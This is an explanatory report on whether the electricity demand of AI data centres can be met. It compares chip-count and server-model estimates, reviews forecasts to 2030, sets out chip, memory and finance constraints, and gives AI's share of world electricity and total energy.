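# Can the electricity demand of AI data centres be met? Its size against world electricity and total energy, and the sources that could supply it

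## Power, energy and the units of comparison

An AI-focused data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Electricity powers the computers and the pumps, fans and chillers that cool them. The largest projects are designed to draw at least one gigawatt (GW), which is about the output of a conventional nuclear reactor, and companies want many of them within a few years.

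The electricity demand of AI data centres can look tiny or alarming, depending on what it is compared with. The world's total energy supply, including fuel as well as electricity, averaged roughly 19,000 GW in 2025, based on figures in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). One more gigawatt would increase that by about 0.005%.

PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and includes northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centres. During a heat wave on 2 July 2026, the load on that grid reached about 162.7 GW even after some customers had cut their use. PJM had about 180 GW of conventional power plants to meet it, according to 凤凰网's *高温叠加AI需求，美国最大电网逼近历史用电极限* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. That left a margin of about 17 GW, but some generators failed just as demand neared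 its peak, S&P Global reported, and PJM had to call on customers whom it pays to cut their use in an emergency. *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026) reported that PJM had also obtained federal authority to temporarily reduce the power use of some data centres.

The size of the grid also matters. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, put Microsoft's planned Fairwater site at 3.3 GW, which is well under 1% of average US generation but about 9% of Britain's. Data centres also cluster, unlike electric cars, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *Energy demand from AI* that this can make them harder for a grid to absorb than their share of world demand suggests.

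### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used. *Measuring electricity*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours of energy in five hours. Data centres require larger units. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours, equal to a thousand gigawatts for one hour.

Demand also rises and falls, so every city and country has both an average and a peak. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, which Epoch AI converts to an average of 1 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the city's peak nearer 1.7 GW. A 1 GW data centre is therefore equal to Seattle's average demand and about 60% of its peak. Either comparison is fair if the writer says which one it is, but many writers do not.

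The national gap is nearly as wide. US power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, an average of 506 GW, according to the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached 759 GW for an hour on 29 July of that year, 50% above that average. The EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* reports this record and attributes it to hot weather on top of a rising trend.

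Even a record week has slack hours in it. In Texas, load averaged 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August 2026, the highest weekly figure to that date, as the EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* shows. The state's highest single hour, a month earlier, was 91.1 GW, according to the EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). (ERCOT is the operator of most of the Texas grid.)

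Yearly electricity use determines how much fuel power plants burn, while peak demand determines how many plants and wires the grid needs, because supply has to match demand at every moment. An AI data centre adds to both because its computers need high, sustained power, particularly while training a model, and they keep running during a heat wave unless someone arranges for them to stop.

### From fuel to chip

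Most of the energy in the fuel never reaches a chip, and the largest loss occurs at the power plant. In a gas-fired plant, burning gas drives a turbine, which drives a generator, and more than half of the energy escapes as heat. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, give average efficiencies of 45% for gas plants and 32% for coal plants. Generating one unit of electricity therefore takes about two units of energy from gas or three from coal.

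The grid then carries the electricity to the site, and the wires lose a little more. US utilities and other suppliers sold about 4,058 TWh in 2025, some 8% less than power plants generated. The loss on the wires is smaller than 8%, because part of that gap is electricity that factories and other large users generated for themselves. A substation at the data centre receives the power. Batteries and backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during outages. Some sites have their own gas plants and take little or nothing from the grid, at least at first.

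Only part of the power an AI data centre draws reaches its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated the split at full load, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For each watt the GPUs use, the rest of the server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, uses another 0.53 watts. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add 14% to that total. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then add 40% to the new total. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt at the GPU (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4).

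A site that draws 1 GW would then divide it roughly like this:

| Where the power goes | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 410 |
| Other parts of the servers | 217 |
| Other computing equipment | 88 |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 286 |

Real sites differ, mostly in their cooling. Across all types of data centre, the IEA estimates that cooling uses about 7% of electricity in efficient large facilities and more than 30% in inefficient ones. As a rough estimate, a fifth of the energy in the gas reaches the GPUs when the electricity comes from a gas plant with 50% efficiency.

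The gigawatt in this example is facility power, which is everything the data centre draws, including cooling and losses. Some published figures cover only the computing equipment, or "IT power", and confusing the two can cause an error of a fifth or more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

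The industry calls this ratio power usage effectiveness (PUE), but normally quotes it as an annual average. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. The ratio at peak is usually a little higher because chillers work hardest on hot summer days, which are often when the grid has the least spare capacity.

Facility power is normally the most a site can draw, and its average draw is lower. A chip's rated power is its draw at peak utilisation, and chips are not always fully busy. Cooling equipment has to cope with the hottest day of the year, so it runs below capacity on most other days. Large sites also open in stages, so an announced figure may include parts that are not yet built. For these reasons, the Energy Institute applies an assumed running rate to data centres' computing power when it estimates their electricity use. If a 1 GW site averaged 80% of its rating (an invented figure, for illustration),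 it would use 7.0 TWh a year instead of the 8.76 TWh it would use at full power.

### Total energy supply

Electricity is only part of the energy an economy uses. Cars burn petrol, boilers burn gas and steelworks burn coal. Total energy supply, which people loosely call primary energy, adds all of this to the energy that goes into power plants. The usual unit is the exajoule (EJ), equal to about 278 TWh. The Energy Institute puts the world total for 2025 at just over 600 EJ, of which fossil fuels made up 86%.

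This total counts all the energy in fuel before it is burned, including the part that will be lost as waste heat. Solar, wind and hydropower use no fuel, so the Energy Institute counts only the electricity they produce. For nuclear plants, it counts the heat that the reactors make to raise steam, which is about three units for each unit of electricity.

The world's dams generated over 50% more electricity than its reactors did, but Rigzone's *Which Country is the World's Biggest Energy Supplier?*, which reproduces the Energy Institute's breakdown, lists hydropower at 16.12 EJ and nuclear power at 31.04 EJ, about twice as much. The counting rule accounts for the whole reversal.

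Until recently the Energy Institute used the substitution method, which counted electricity from sources such as solar as the amount of fossil fuel a plant would have needed to produce the same electricity. Ritchie and Rosado explain that 100 TWh of solar power was counted as 250 TWh under that method and is counted as 100 TWh under the present one. A percentage of "primary energy" from an older article may therefore not be comparable with one from 2026.

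For a data centre, the full conversion goes as follows. Take a site that draws 1 GW in every hour of the year:

- 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh of electricity.
- 8.76 TWh ÷ 278 TWh per exajoule = 0.0315 EJ, or about 0.032 EJ of electricity.
- 0.0315 EJ ÷ 0.5 = 0.063 EJ of gas, if the electricity comes from a gas plant that is 50% efficient.

The same site therefore has several sizes in the energy statistics, depending on its supplier. (The figures leave out losses on the wires.)

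| Source of the electricity | Energy counted per unit of electricity | Total energy supply for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind or hydropower | 1 | 0.032 EJ |
| Gas, at 50% efficiency | 2 | 0.063 EJ |
| Coal or nuclear, at about 33% | 3 | 0.095 EJ |

Even the largest of these is less than 0.02% of the world total, but the factor of two or three matters when many sites are added together. Dividing a data centre's electricity by 600 EJ without first converting it to fuel compares a figure measured after the heat loss with a total measured mostly before it. For a site that runs on gas, the resulting share is about half what it should be.

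### Capacity factor and firm capacity

Power plants, like data centres, run below their rated power on average, usually by a much wider margin. A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce. Its capacity factor is the energy it produced over some period, divided by what it would have produced at full power throughout. US solar farms averaged 24.0% in 2025, according to the EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. At that rate, one gigawatt of solar panels yields 2.1 TWh a year, so matching the 8.76 TWh of the data centre above would take about 4.2 GW of panels.

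Solar power can match a data centre's electricity use over a year more easily than it can match it hour by hour. Solar's capacity factor, its average output as a share of its maximum, was 31.9% in June and 13.1% in December, and panels produce nothing at night. US nuclear plants averaged 91.1%, so a gigawatt of nuclear capacity generates far more electricity over a year than a gigawatt of solar capacity.

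The United States had about 1,281 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025 and an average output of 506 GW, or about 40% of capacity. Only some of the other 60% is available for data centres. It includes solar farms after dark, wind farms in still weather and plants that are down for repair. It also includes peaking plants, which typically run at capacity factors below 15% because grid operators reserve them for the afternoons of the year when demand is highest.

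The capacity that counts on those afternoons is firm capacity, which an operator can rely on when the grid is under most strain. *Capacity vs. Energy*, by ISO New England, the company that runs the region's grid, reports that New England had more than 32,000 megawatts of capacity in the winter of 2017–18, about 50% more than the forecast winter peak of 21,197 megawatts. But during two weeks of extreme cold, some generators shut down, others had to reduce their output, and the region came "perilously close" to running short.

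ISO New England describes this as a near-shortage of energy, since the capacity existed. The distinction hardly matters to customers, because thousands of megawatts listed in the tables were unavailable in the weeks when people needed them. Grid operators therefore credit each plant with only part of its rated power, known as its accredited capacity, and a new data centre's demand has to fit within what is left of the accredited total.

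## How much electricity AI uses and how fast demand may grow

Current figures for AI's electricity use are estimates, because public data on the industry are patchy and AI chips often share a building with ordinary servers. Some researchers multiply the number of AI chips sold by the power each chip needs. Others model the equipment in all the world's data centres and calculate how much electricity it uses.

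### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity worldwide was about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It used quarterly sales from the financial documents of five chipmakers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) to count each type of chip, then multiplied each count by the chip's rated power, for a total of about 12 GW. It multiplied this total by 2.5 to convert chip power to facility power. The resulting 30 GW is close to the peak demand of New York State, about 31 GW.

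The count omits smaller chipmakers, though Epoch AI thinks this makes no meaningful difference, and part of the last quarter is extrapolated. A bigger caveat is that the estimate assumes every chip sold is installed and running at full power at once.

### Modelling data centres

The IEA's estimate covers all data centres, including those that store files or stream video. Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the agency's special report of April 2026, start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. Together with an assumed lifetime, this gives the number in use. They then estimate the average power of a server:

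average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation is the share of a server's computing capacity that is in use. A hypothetical server that draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 kilowatts at most would average 3 + 0.6 × (10 − 3), or 7.2 kilowatts, at 60% utilisation. The model adds the power used by storage and network equipment, multiplies by the PUE for each type of data centre and region, and sums the results.

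Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres in the United States used 224 TWh, those in China 117 TWh and those in Europe 72 TWh.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew much faster, by about 50%. Spencer and Singh expect these sites to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies that they used a little under 155 TWh in 2025. That would be about a third of all data centres' electricity use, and the AI-focused sites would account for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that the industry added that year.

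### Reconciling the two estimates

Thirty gigawatts of capacity running at full power for a year would use 263 TWh (30 GW × 8,760 hours), at least 70% more than the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two estimates cover.

The largest correction is for timing, because the 30 GW is the capacity at the end of December 2025, while the IEA's figure is the electricity the sites used over the whole year. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If AI capacity grew steadily from 15 GW to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW, which would use 190 TWh in a year at full power.

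The estimate also depends on overheads such as cooling. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 is for a site at full load, and cooling uses less power on average over a whole year. Spencer and Singh put the average PUE of hyperscale data centres, the huge facilities run by companies such as Google and Microsoft, at 1.13. Using 1.13 instead of 1.4 lowers the multiplier to about 2 and the total from 190 TWh to about 150 TWh. If chips then averaged 80% of their rated power, another invented figure, the total would be about 120 TWh.

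These corrections overshoot slightly, perhaps because the definitions differ. The IEA's figure covers AI-focused data centres, including their ordinary servers and storage, but leaves out AI chips in general-purpose data centres. It is reasonable to conclude that AI used between 120 and 190 TWh in 2025, and that the two methods do not contradict each other.

For data centres of all kinds, the gap between capacity and average use is even wider. Spencer and Singh estimate that the world had 114 GW of installed data-centre capacity in 2025 and used an average of 48% of it. Multiplying data centres' listed capacity in gigawatts by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, therefore gives about twice the electricity they use.

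### The largest sites and the largest training runs

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. In August 2024 the largest had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. By late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. Computing that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times a year, while power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3 times. The ratio is 1.43, so each watt did about 43% more computing each year, close to the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI finds in AI hardware.

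The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, was once the largest AI data centre. It had reached 1.1 GW by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site that draws on Epoch AI's database. By November the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first phase of a new Meta site, due to open by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW.

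A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model, and the biggest runs are a main reason for building such large sites. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the US electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecast how much power the largest run will need. The method starts from three growth rates, which Epoch AI sets out:

- The computing that goes into a leading model has grown by four to five times a year, and the forecast assumes that this will continue.
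- Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, so some of the extra computing needs no extra power.
- Training runs have been getting longer, by 26% to 50% a year. A longer run spreads the same computing over more days and so needs less power at any one time. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers want new models quickly, so the forecast assumes that growth in length will slow to between 10% and 20% a year.

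Power growth is the first rate divided by the other two. Mid-range values give growth of 2.8 times a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15). The full forecast is that power will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and that the largest run will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The largest runs in mid-2025 needed somewhat more than 0.1 GW.

Over five years, the gap between 2.2 and 2.9 compounds to a factor of four, which accounts for the whole range from 4 to 16 GW. Power demand therefore depends largely on whether developers respond to the limit on a run's length by buying more chips or by accepting slower growth in computing. Epoch AI says either could happen, and it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power.

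So far the lower end looks more likely. The power capacity of the largest data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate a training run that needed 0.1 GW in 2025 would need about 6 GW in 2030. A run can also be spread across several data centres, so the largest run could use more power than any one of them can supply.

### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of AI's total electricity demand have to cover the use of models as well as their training. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that AI power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (the use of finished models to answer requests). Less than a year later, Spencer and Singh wrote that the balance had already shifted decisively to inference.

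The figures below use different units, and some cover all data centres while others cover only AI. Each is a total for its year, including what already exists.

| Forecast | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Singh, Base Case | All data centres, world, 2030 | 945 TWh (226 GW installed) |
| Spencer and Singh, Base Case | AI-focused data centres, world, 2030 | about 465 TWh |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI, world, 2030 | over 100 GW |
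| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI, United States, 2030 | over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, if the trend continues | AI, United States, 2030 | 100 GW |
| RAND | AI, world, 2030 | up to 327 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | All data centres, United States, 2028 | 325–580 TWh |

(The IEA usually rounds 945 TWh to 950. The RAND figure appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The last row is from Shehabi and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.)

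The IEA's forecast of 465 TWh is close to the 100 GW forecast from EPRI and Epoch AI. In 2025, year-end capacity was 30 GW and electricity use was about 155 TWh. At that ratio, 100 GW corresponds to roughly 520 TWh. The two groups worked separately, one from server shipments and the other from chip production, investment and outside estimates, so their agreement makes both forecasts somewhat more credible. However, a wrong forecast of chip supply would throw off both.

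RAND, an American research organisation, forecasts far higher demand. Its 327 GW would correspond to about 1,700 TWh a year for AI alone, more than the IEA's highest case for all data centres in 2035. RAND assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially. It expected about 21 GW of AI capacity in 2025, and the later chip count gave a higher figure, so its near-term forecast has held up, but when exponential forecasts fail, it is usually in the later years.

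Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the United States is also an extrapolation. At the same ratio, it implies about 520 TWh for AI alone, but Spencer and Singh expect all American data centres to use only 426 TWh in 2030. A year earlier, EPRI and Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW plausible for the country. They started from an estimate of 5 GW, which now looks low given the chip count.

The Lawrence Berkeley range for 2028 is closer to the IEA's projection than it appears. If American demand grows steadily between the IEA's figures for 2025 and 2030, it would reach about 330 TWh in 2028, which is at the bottom of the laboratory's range. The laboratory also started from a higher estimate for 2023, 176 TWh compared with the IEA's 154 TWh.

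Much of the disagreement is over how soon growth will slow. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, but tripling their use by 2030 would require growth of only about 25% a year. If growth continued at 50%, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. Spencer and Singh expect a slowdown because chips, electrical equipment, grid connections and money are in short supply. They also lowered their upper estimate for all data centres, the IEA's "Lift-Off Case". In the IEA's 2025 report, consumption in that case tripled between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. In the 2026 edition it reaches 1,008 TWh.

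The IEA's cases for 2030 fall within about a tenth of its Base Case, which seems too narrow a range for an industry that can grow 50% in a year. Even in the lowest case, "Headwinds", in which people adopt AI more slowly and investment falls, demand reaches 833 TWh in 2030. The cases for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh, and the IEA calls those figures exploratory.

Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, had changed little since the previous year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency still warned that data centres' demand could double by 2030.

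### Energy per task

The energy used by a single chatbot question is a poor measure of AI's demand, though people often use it as one. Three estimates of that energy are all below what a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini model, and OpenAI reports 0.34 for the average ChatGPT query.

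The energy used per prompt has fallen fast. Google reported a 33-fold drop for its own prompts in the year to May 2025. Better chips were part of the reason, but software improvements contributed more. Researchers have estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Companies have also learned to process requests in groups and reuse stored results.

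Spencer and Singh estimate that ten billion simple queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. As they point out, the companies must want the many gigawatts they plan for something else, and none of those that publish energy per query has said how it will divide that capacity between uses.

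AI is using more electricity in large part because its tasks have changed. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent plans a job, uses other software and checks its own work, so a single request can set off many rounds of computing. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating a short text. In the IEA's comparison, the GPUs used 0.05 watt-hours when a medium-sized model wrote a simple text and about 50 watt-hours when an agent used reasoning to do a job of several steps. The IEA gives the agent figure only as an order of magnitude.

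Ten billion tasks a day, at 50 watt-hours each, would use 183 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The world does not run that many such tasks today. But an agent can work overnight without anyone reading its output, so human attention no longer limits how much computing a person can start.

Lower costs also encourage use. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. ChatGPT grew from about 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Efficiency has so far slowed the growth of AI's electricity demand but has not come close to stopping it.

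### Do the forecasts count projects that will never exist?

Sceptics have good historical reasons to doubt forecasts of rapid growth. Around 2000, Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has studied computers' electricity use for decades, helped to refute a popular claim that the internet would soon take half of US electricity. Masanet and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the computing done in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6% because efficiency gains offset almost all of the growth.

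Koomey and Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy research institute RMI, have argued that today's forecasts repeat the old mistake of overestimating demand. A developer who wants one data centre may ask several utilities for power and build wherever the first answer comes from, but each utility counts the project in its forecast. Other developers have no customer or finance and hope to sell a site with a grid connection.

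The Texas figures support this. Large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, were asking to connect 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW in January 2026. The January 2026 figure is more than two and a half times the most the state's grid has ever supplied. Spencer and Singh, whose draft Koomey reviewed, agree that lists of connection requests are not a reliable guide to demand.

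But the IEA and Epoch AI base their totals on counts of servers and chips, not on those lists. A manufacturer sells each chip only once, however many utilities its buyer has approached, so the objection applies much less to the world forecasts than to a utility that adds up its connection requests. The forecasts could still be wrong, because chipmakers' projected sales also depend on customers who may change their minds.

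The IEA has also used satellite images to examine 21 large AI sites in the United States, each with a planned capacity of 0.6 to 5 GW. Their floor space tripled in 18 months, as did their estimated capacity, which was more than 6 GW at the start of 2026. By November the agency was watching 93 AI sites, and their capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The tenfold growth must refer to these sites only, since the capacity of all data centres rose by 37% between 2023 and 2025. The same report puts the combined demand of fewer than 100 dedicated AI projects at 50 GW, about Britain's peak demand.

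Epoch AI compiles a similar database from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. The images show cooling equipment on the roofs, which helps researchers estimate how much power a site can use.

Planned data-centre capacity can be far larger than what is already running. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, at Abilene in Texas, and projected a total of more than 9 GW by 2029. Six more American sites were under construction. Some projects also fail. Local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, and developers in China have cancelled many.

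Satellite images can also mislead, because a finished hall may be half empty. The IEA infers capacity from floor space, but operators install servers gradually and often request a larger connection than they need at first. Even so, the 50 GW of identified projects would cover much of the 70 GW that must be added after the end of 2025 to reach 100 GW of AI capacity by 2030. The sceptics are right about the Texas queue, but the world figure remains large even after allowing for their argument. The data for 2025 show nothing like the flat demand of the decade after 2010.

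### Chips, memory and money

Demand can also fall short because companies cannot get the computers. The worst shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks shrank from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start operating, so IEA analysts expect the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

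Spencer and Singh cite estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and losses, that is about 30 GW of facility power a year, as much as all AI data centres had at the end of 2025. Capacity could therefore double to about 60 GW in 2026, but it could not double again in 2027, because that would take another 60 GW in a single year.

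Shortages of other materials, such as helium, could tighten the limit. Chip factories use helium to cool their machines and have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026 and obstructed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf, have been relying on stocks and other suppliers.

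Money may limit the growth of AI data centres sooner than the supply of memory does. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. New Carlisle cost less, at $35 billion for 1.1 GW. The leading cloud companies planned to invest about $715 billion in 2026. If they spent all of it on AI data centres at the IEA's cost per gigawatt, they could buy 14 to 18 GW, well below what the memory supply allows.

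The same prices make RAND's forecast hard to believe. If AI capacity grows as fast as memory supply allows, it will reach about 90 GW at the end of 2027. Reaching RAND's 327 GW three years later would then require adding nearly 80 GW a year, at a cost of more than $3 trillion a year. The IEA expects investment in data centres of all kinds to total $3.9 trillion over the five years from 2026 to 2030.

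Until recently, the big technology companies paid for their data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, whose willingness to fund it can change much faster than the supply of memory chips.

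An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, according to Reuters (2026) in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. In August, before the fall, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion had concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

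Share prices do not reliably predict construction. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the newer cloud companies lost almost all the market value they had gained since the previous March, and the large companies' value stagnated. Yet the leading companies announced plans to invest 75% more in 2026 than they had in 2025. A longer fall in share prices would make borrowing more expensive, and the smaller companies, which have less income of their own, would probably cut back first. Data centres that are nearly complete would still open because their owners have already paid for most of the equipment, so the effect on electricity demand would come mainly from sites where construction has not begun.

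## AI's share of world electricity and total energy

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA puts at 28,600 TWh. AI-focused data centres used a little under 155 TWh, or 0.5%. All AI computing used an estimated 120 to 190 TWh, or 0.4% to 0.7%.

The IEA also gives a lower figure for all data centres, 1.5%, on its introductory web page *Artificial intelligence*. Spencer and Singh give both 1.5% and 1.7% for 2025, in different chapters. Neither source explains the difference. The lower figure may be left over from 2024, when data centres used 416 TWh of the roughly 27,800 TWh used worldwide, or 1.5%. It could also be a share of generation, which is larger than consumption. Solar panels generated nearly 2,700 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA, and the Energy Institute puts solar's share of all generation at 8.7%, so the total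 was about 31,000 TWh. Data centres' share of that is just under 1.6%. The 1.7% figure is better for comparing data centres' consumption with the world's.

### Share of total energy

The world consumes 103 EJ of electricity a year, about a sixth of its total energy supply of just over 600 EJ. Data centres therefore account for a smaller share of total energy than of electricity. They use 485 TWh, or 1.75 EJ, which is 0.3% of the total energy supply.

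A fairer figure counts the fuel burned, which depends on the world's generation mix. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that coal supplied 34% of electricity in 2025, gas 21%, renewables 34% and nuclear power about 9%, which leaves some 2% for oil and other sources. At three units of energy per unit of electricity for coal, oil and nuclear power, two for gas and one for renewables, the average is:

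(0.34 × 3) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.34 × 1) + (0.09 × 3) + (0.02 × 3) = 2.1

On this basis, data centres accounted for 3.7 EJ, or 0.6% of total energy supply. Nearly half of their electricity use is in the United States, where gas supplies a larger share of electricity and coal a smaller one, but the American mix also averages about 2.1.

The 2030 totals are forecasts. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, a news report on the IEA's annual electricity outlook, gives world consumption of 33,600 TWh, after growth of 3.6% a year. Electricity demand will grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Total energy demand should therefore grow by no more than about 1.4% a year, which would take it to around 640 EJ. The table uses that total, and its last column counts about two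 units of energy for each unit of electricity.

| | Electricity used | Share of world electricity | Share of total energy, as electricity | Share of total energy, as fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | about 155 TWh | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All data centres, 2030 | 945 TWh | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2030 | about 465 TWh | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

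The forecasts for 2030 may be too low, but AI's share would still be small unless they were very far off. Even RAND's figure of 327 GW for AI would be about 5% of the world's electricity and 2% of its total energy.

Data centres' share of the world's energy would be larger if wasted energy were excluded. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the head of the energy think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the total supply is wasted as heat. That would leave about 200 EJ, and data centres' 1.75 EJ of electricity is still a little under 1% of that.

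### Share of growth

Data centres account for a much larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of the total, and new power plants have to cover that growth. World electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. Data centres added about 70 TWh of this, or 9%, which is five times their share of consumption. AI-focused sites alone added about 50 TWh, or 6%. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030.

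Total energy demand rose by 8 EJ in the same year. Data centres used 0.25 EJ more electricity, which was 3% of that increase, or between 6% and 7% counting the fuel burned to generate it.

Solar panels generated about 600 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase larger than the total electricity use of the world's data centres. *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports a forecast that output from all renewables will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030. One year of that growth is more than the 945 TWh that data centres are expected to use in 2030.

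These comparisons show that the world can add generation on the necessary scale, but not that it will be available to data centres, because other users want it too. The 2026 electricity outlook forecasts that demand will rise by about 1,100 TWh a year, slightly more than the expected growth in renewables, so gas and nuclear plants have to supply the rest.

Much of the new solar power is also outside the country where data centre demand is growing most. China accounted for about 55% of the growth in solar output in 2025, roughly 330 TWh, while its data centres used only 15 TWh more than the year before. American data centres used 41 TWh more, nearly 60% of the world increase, and no cable carries Chinese solar power to the United States.

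### Other uses of electricity

Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings other than data centres accounted for most of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. Electric vehicles used 38% more electricity than in 2024, a growth rate more than double that of data centres, but the IEA describes the contribution of each to overall growth as relatively slim.

Cooling is harder to rank because the figures for homes and commercial buildings already include air conditioning. Evans reports that cooling is set to provide 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is the service people get from energy, such as heat removed from a room. An air conditioner can remove several units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, so the 40% cannot be compared directly with data centres' tenth of the growth in electricity demand.

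Weather alone can change electricity demand substantially. An early monsoon held India's demand growth to 1.6% in 2025, and the IEA expects 7% in 2026. Global cooling needs were 6% below the 2024 record, which is one reason electricity demand grew more slowly. In a hotter year, data centres would have accounted for a smaller share of the growth even if they had used just as much power.

### Countries, regions and counties

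Data centres are spread unevenly, so their share of a country's electricity can be far from the world average. The United States uses about 14% of the world's electricity but 46% of the electricity that goes to data centres. Data centres use 5.5% of American electricity (224 TWh out of sales of 4,058 TWh), compared with an average of 1.1% in the rest of the world. Spencer and Singh note that 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have 9% of data-centre capacity.

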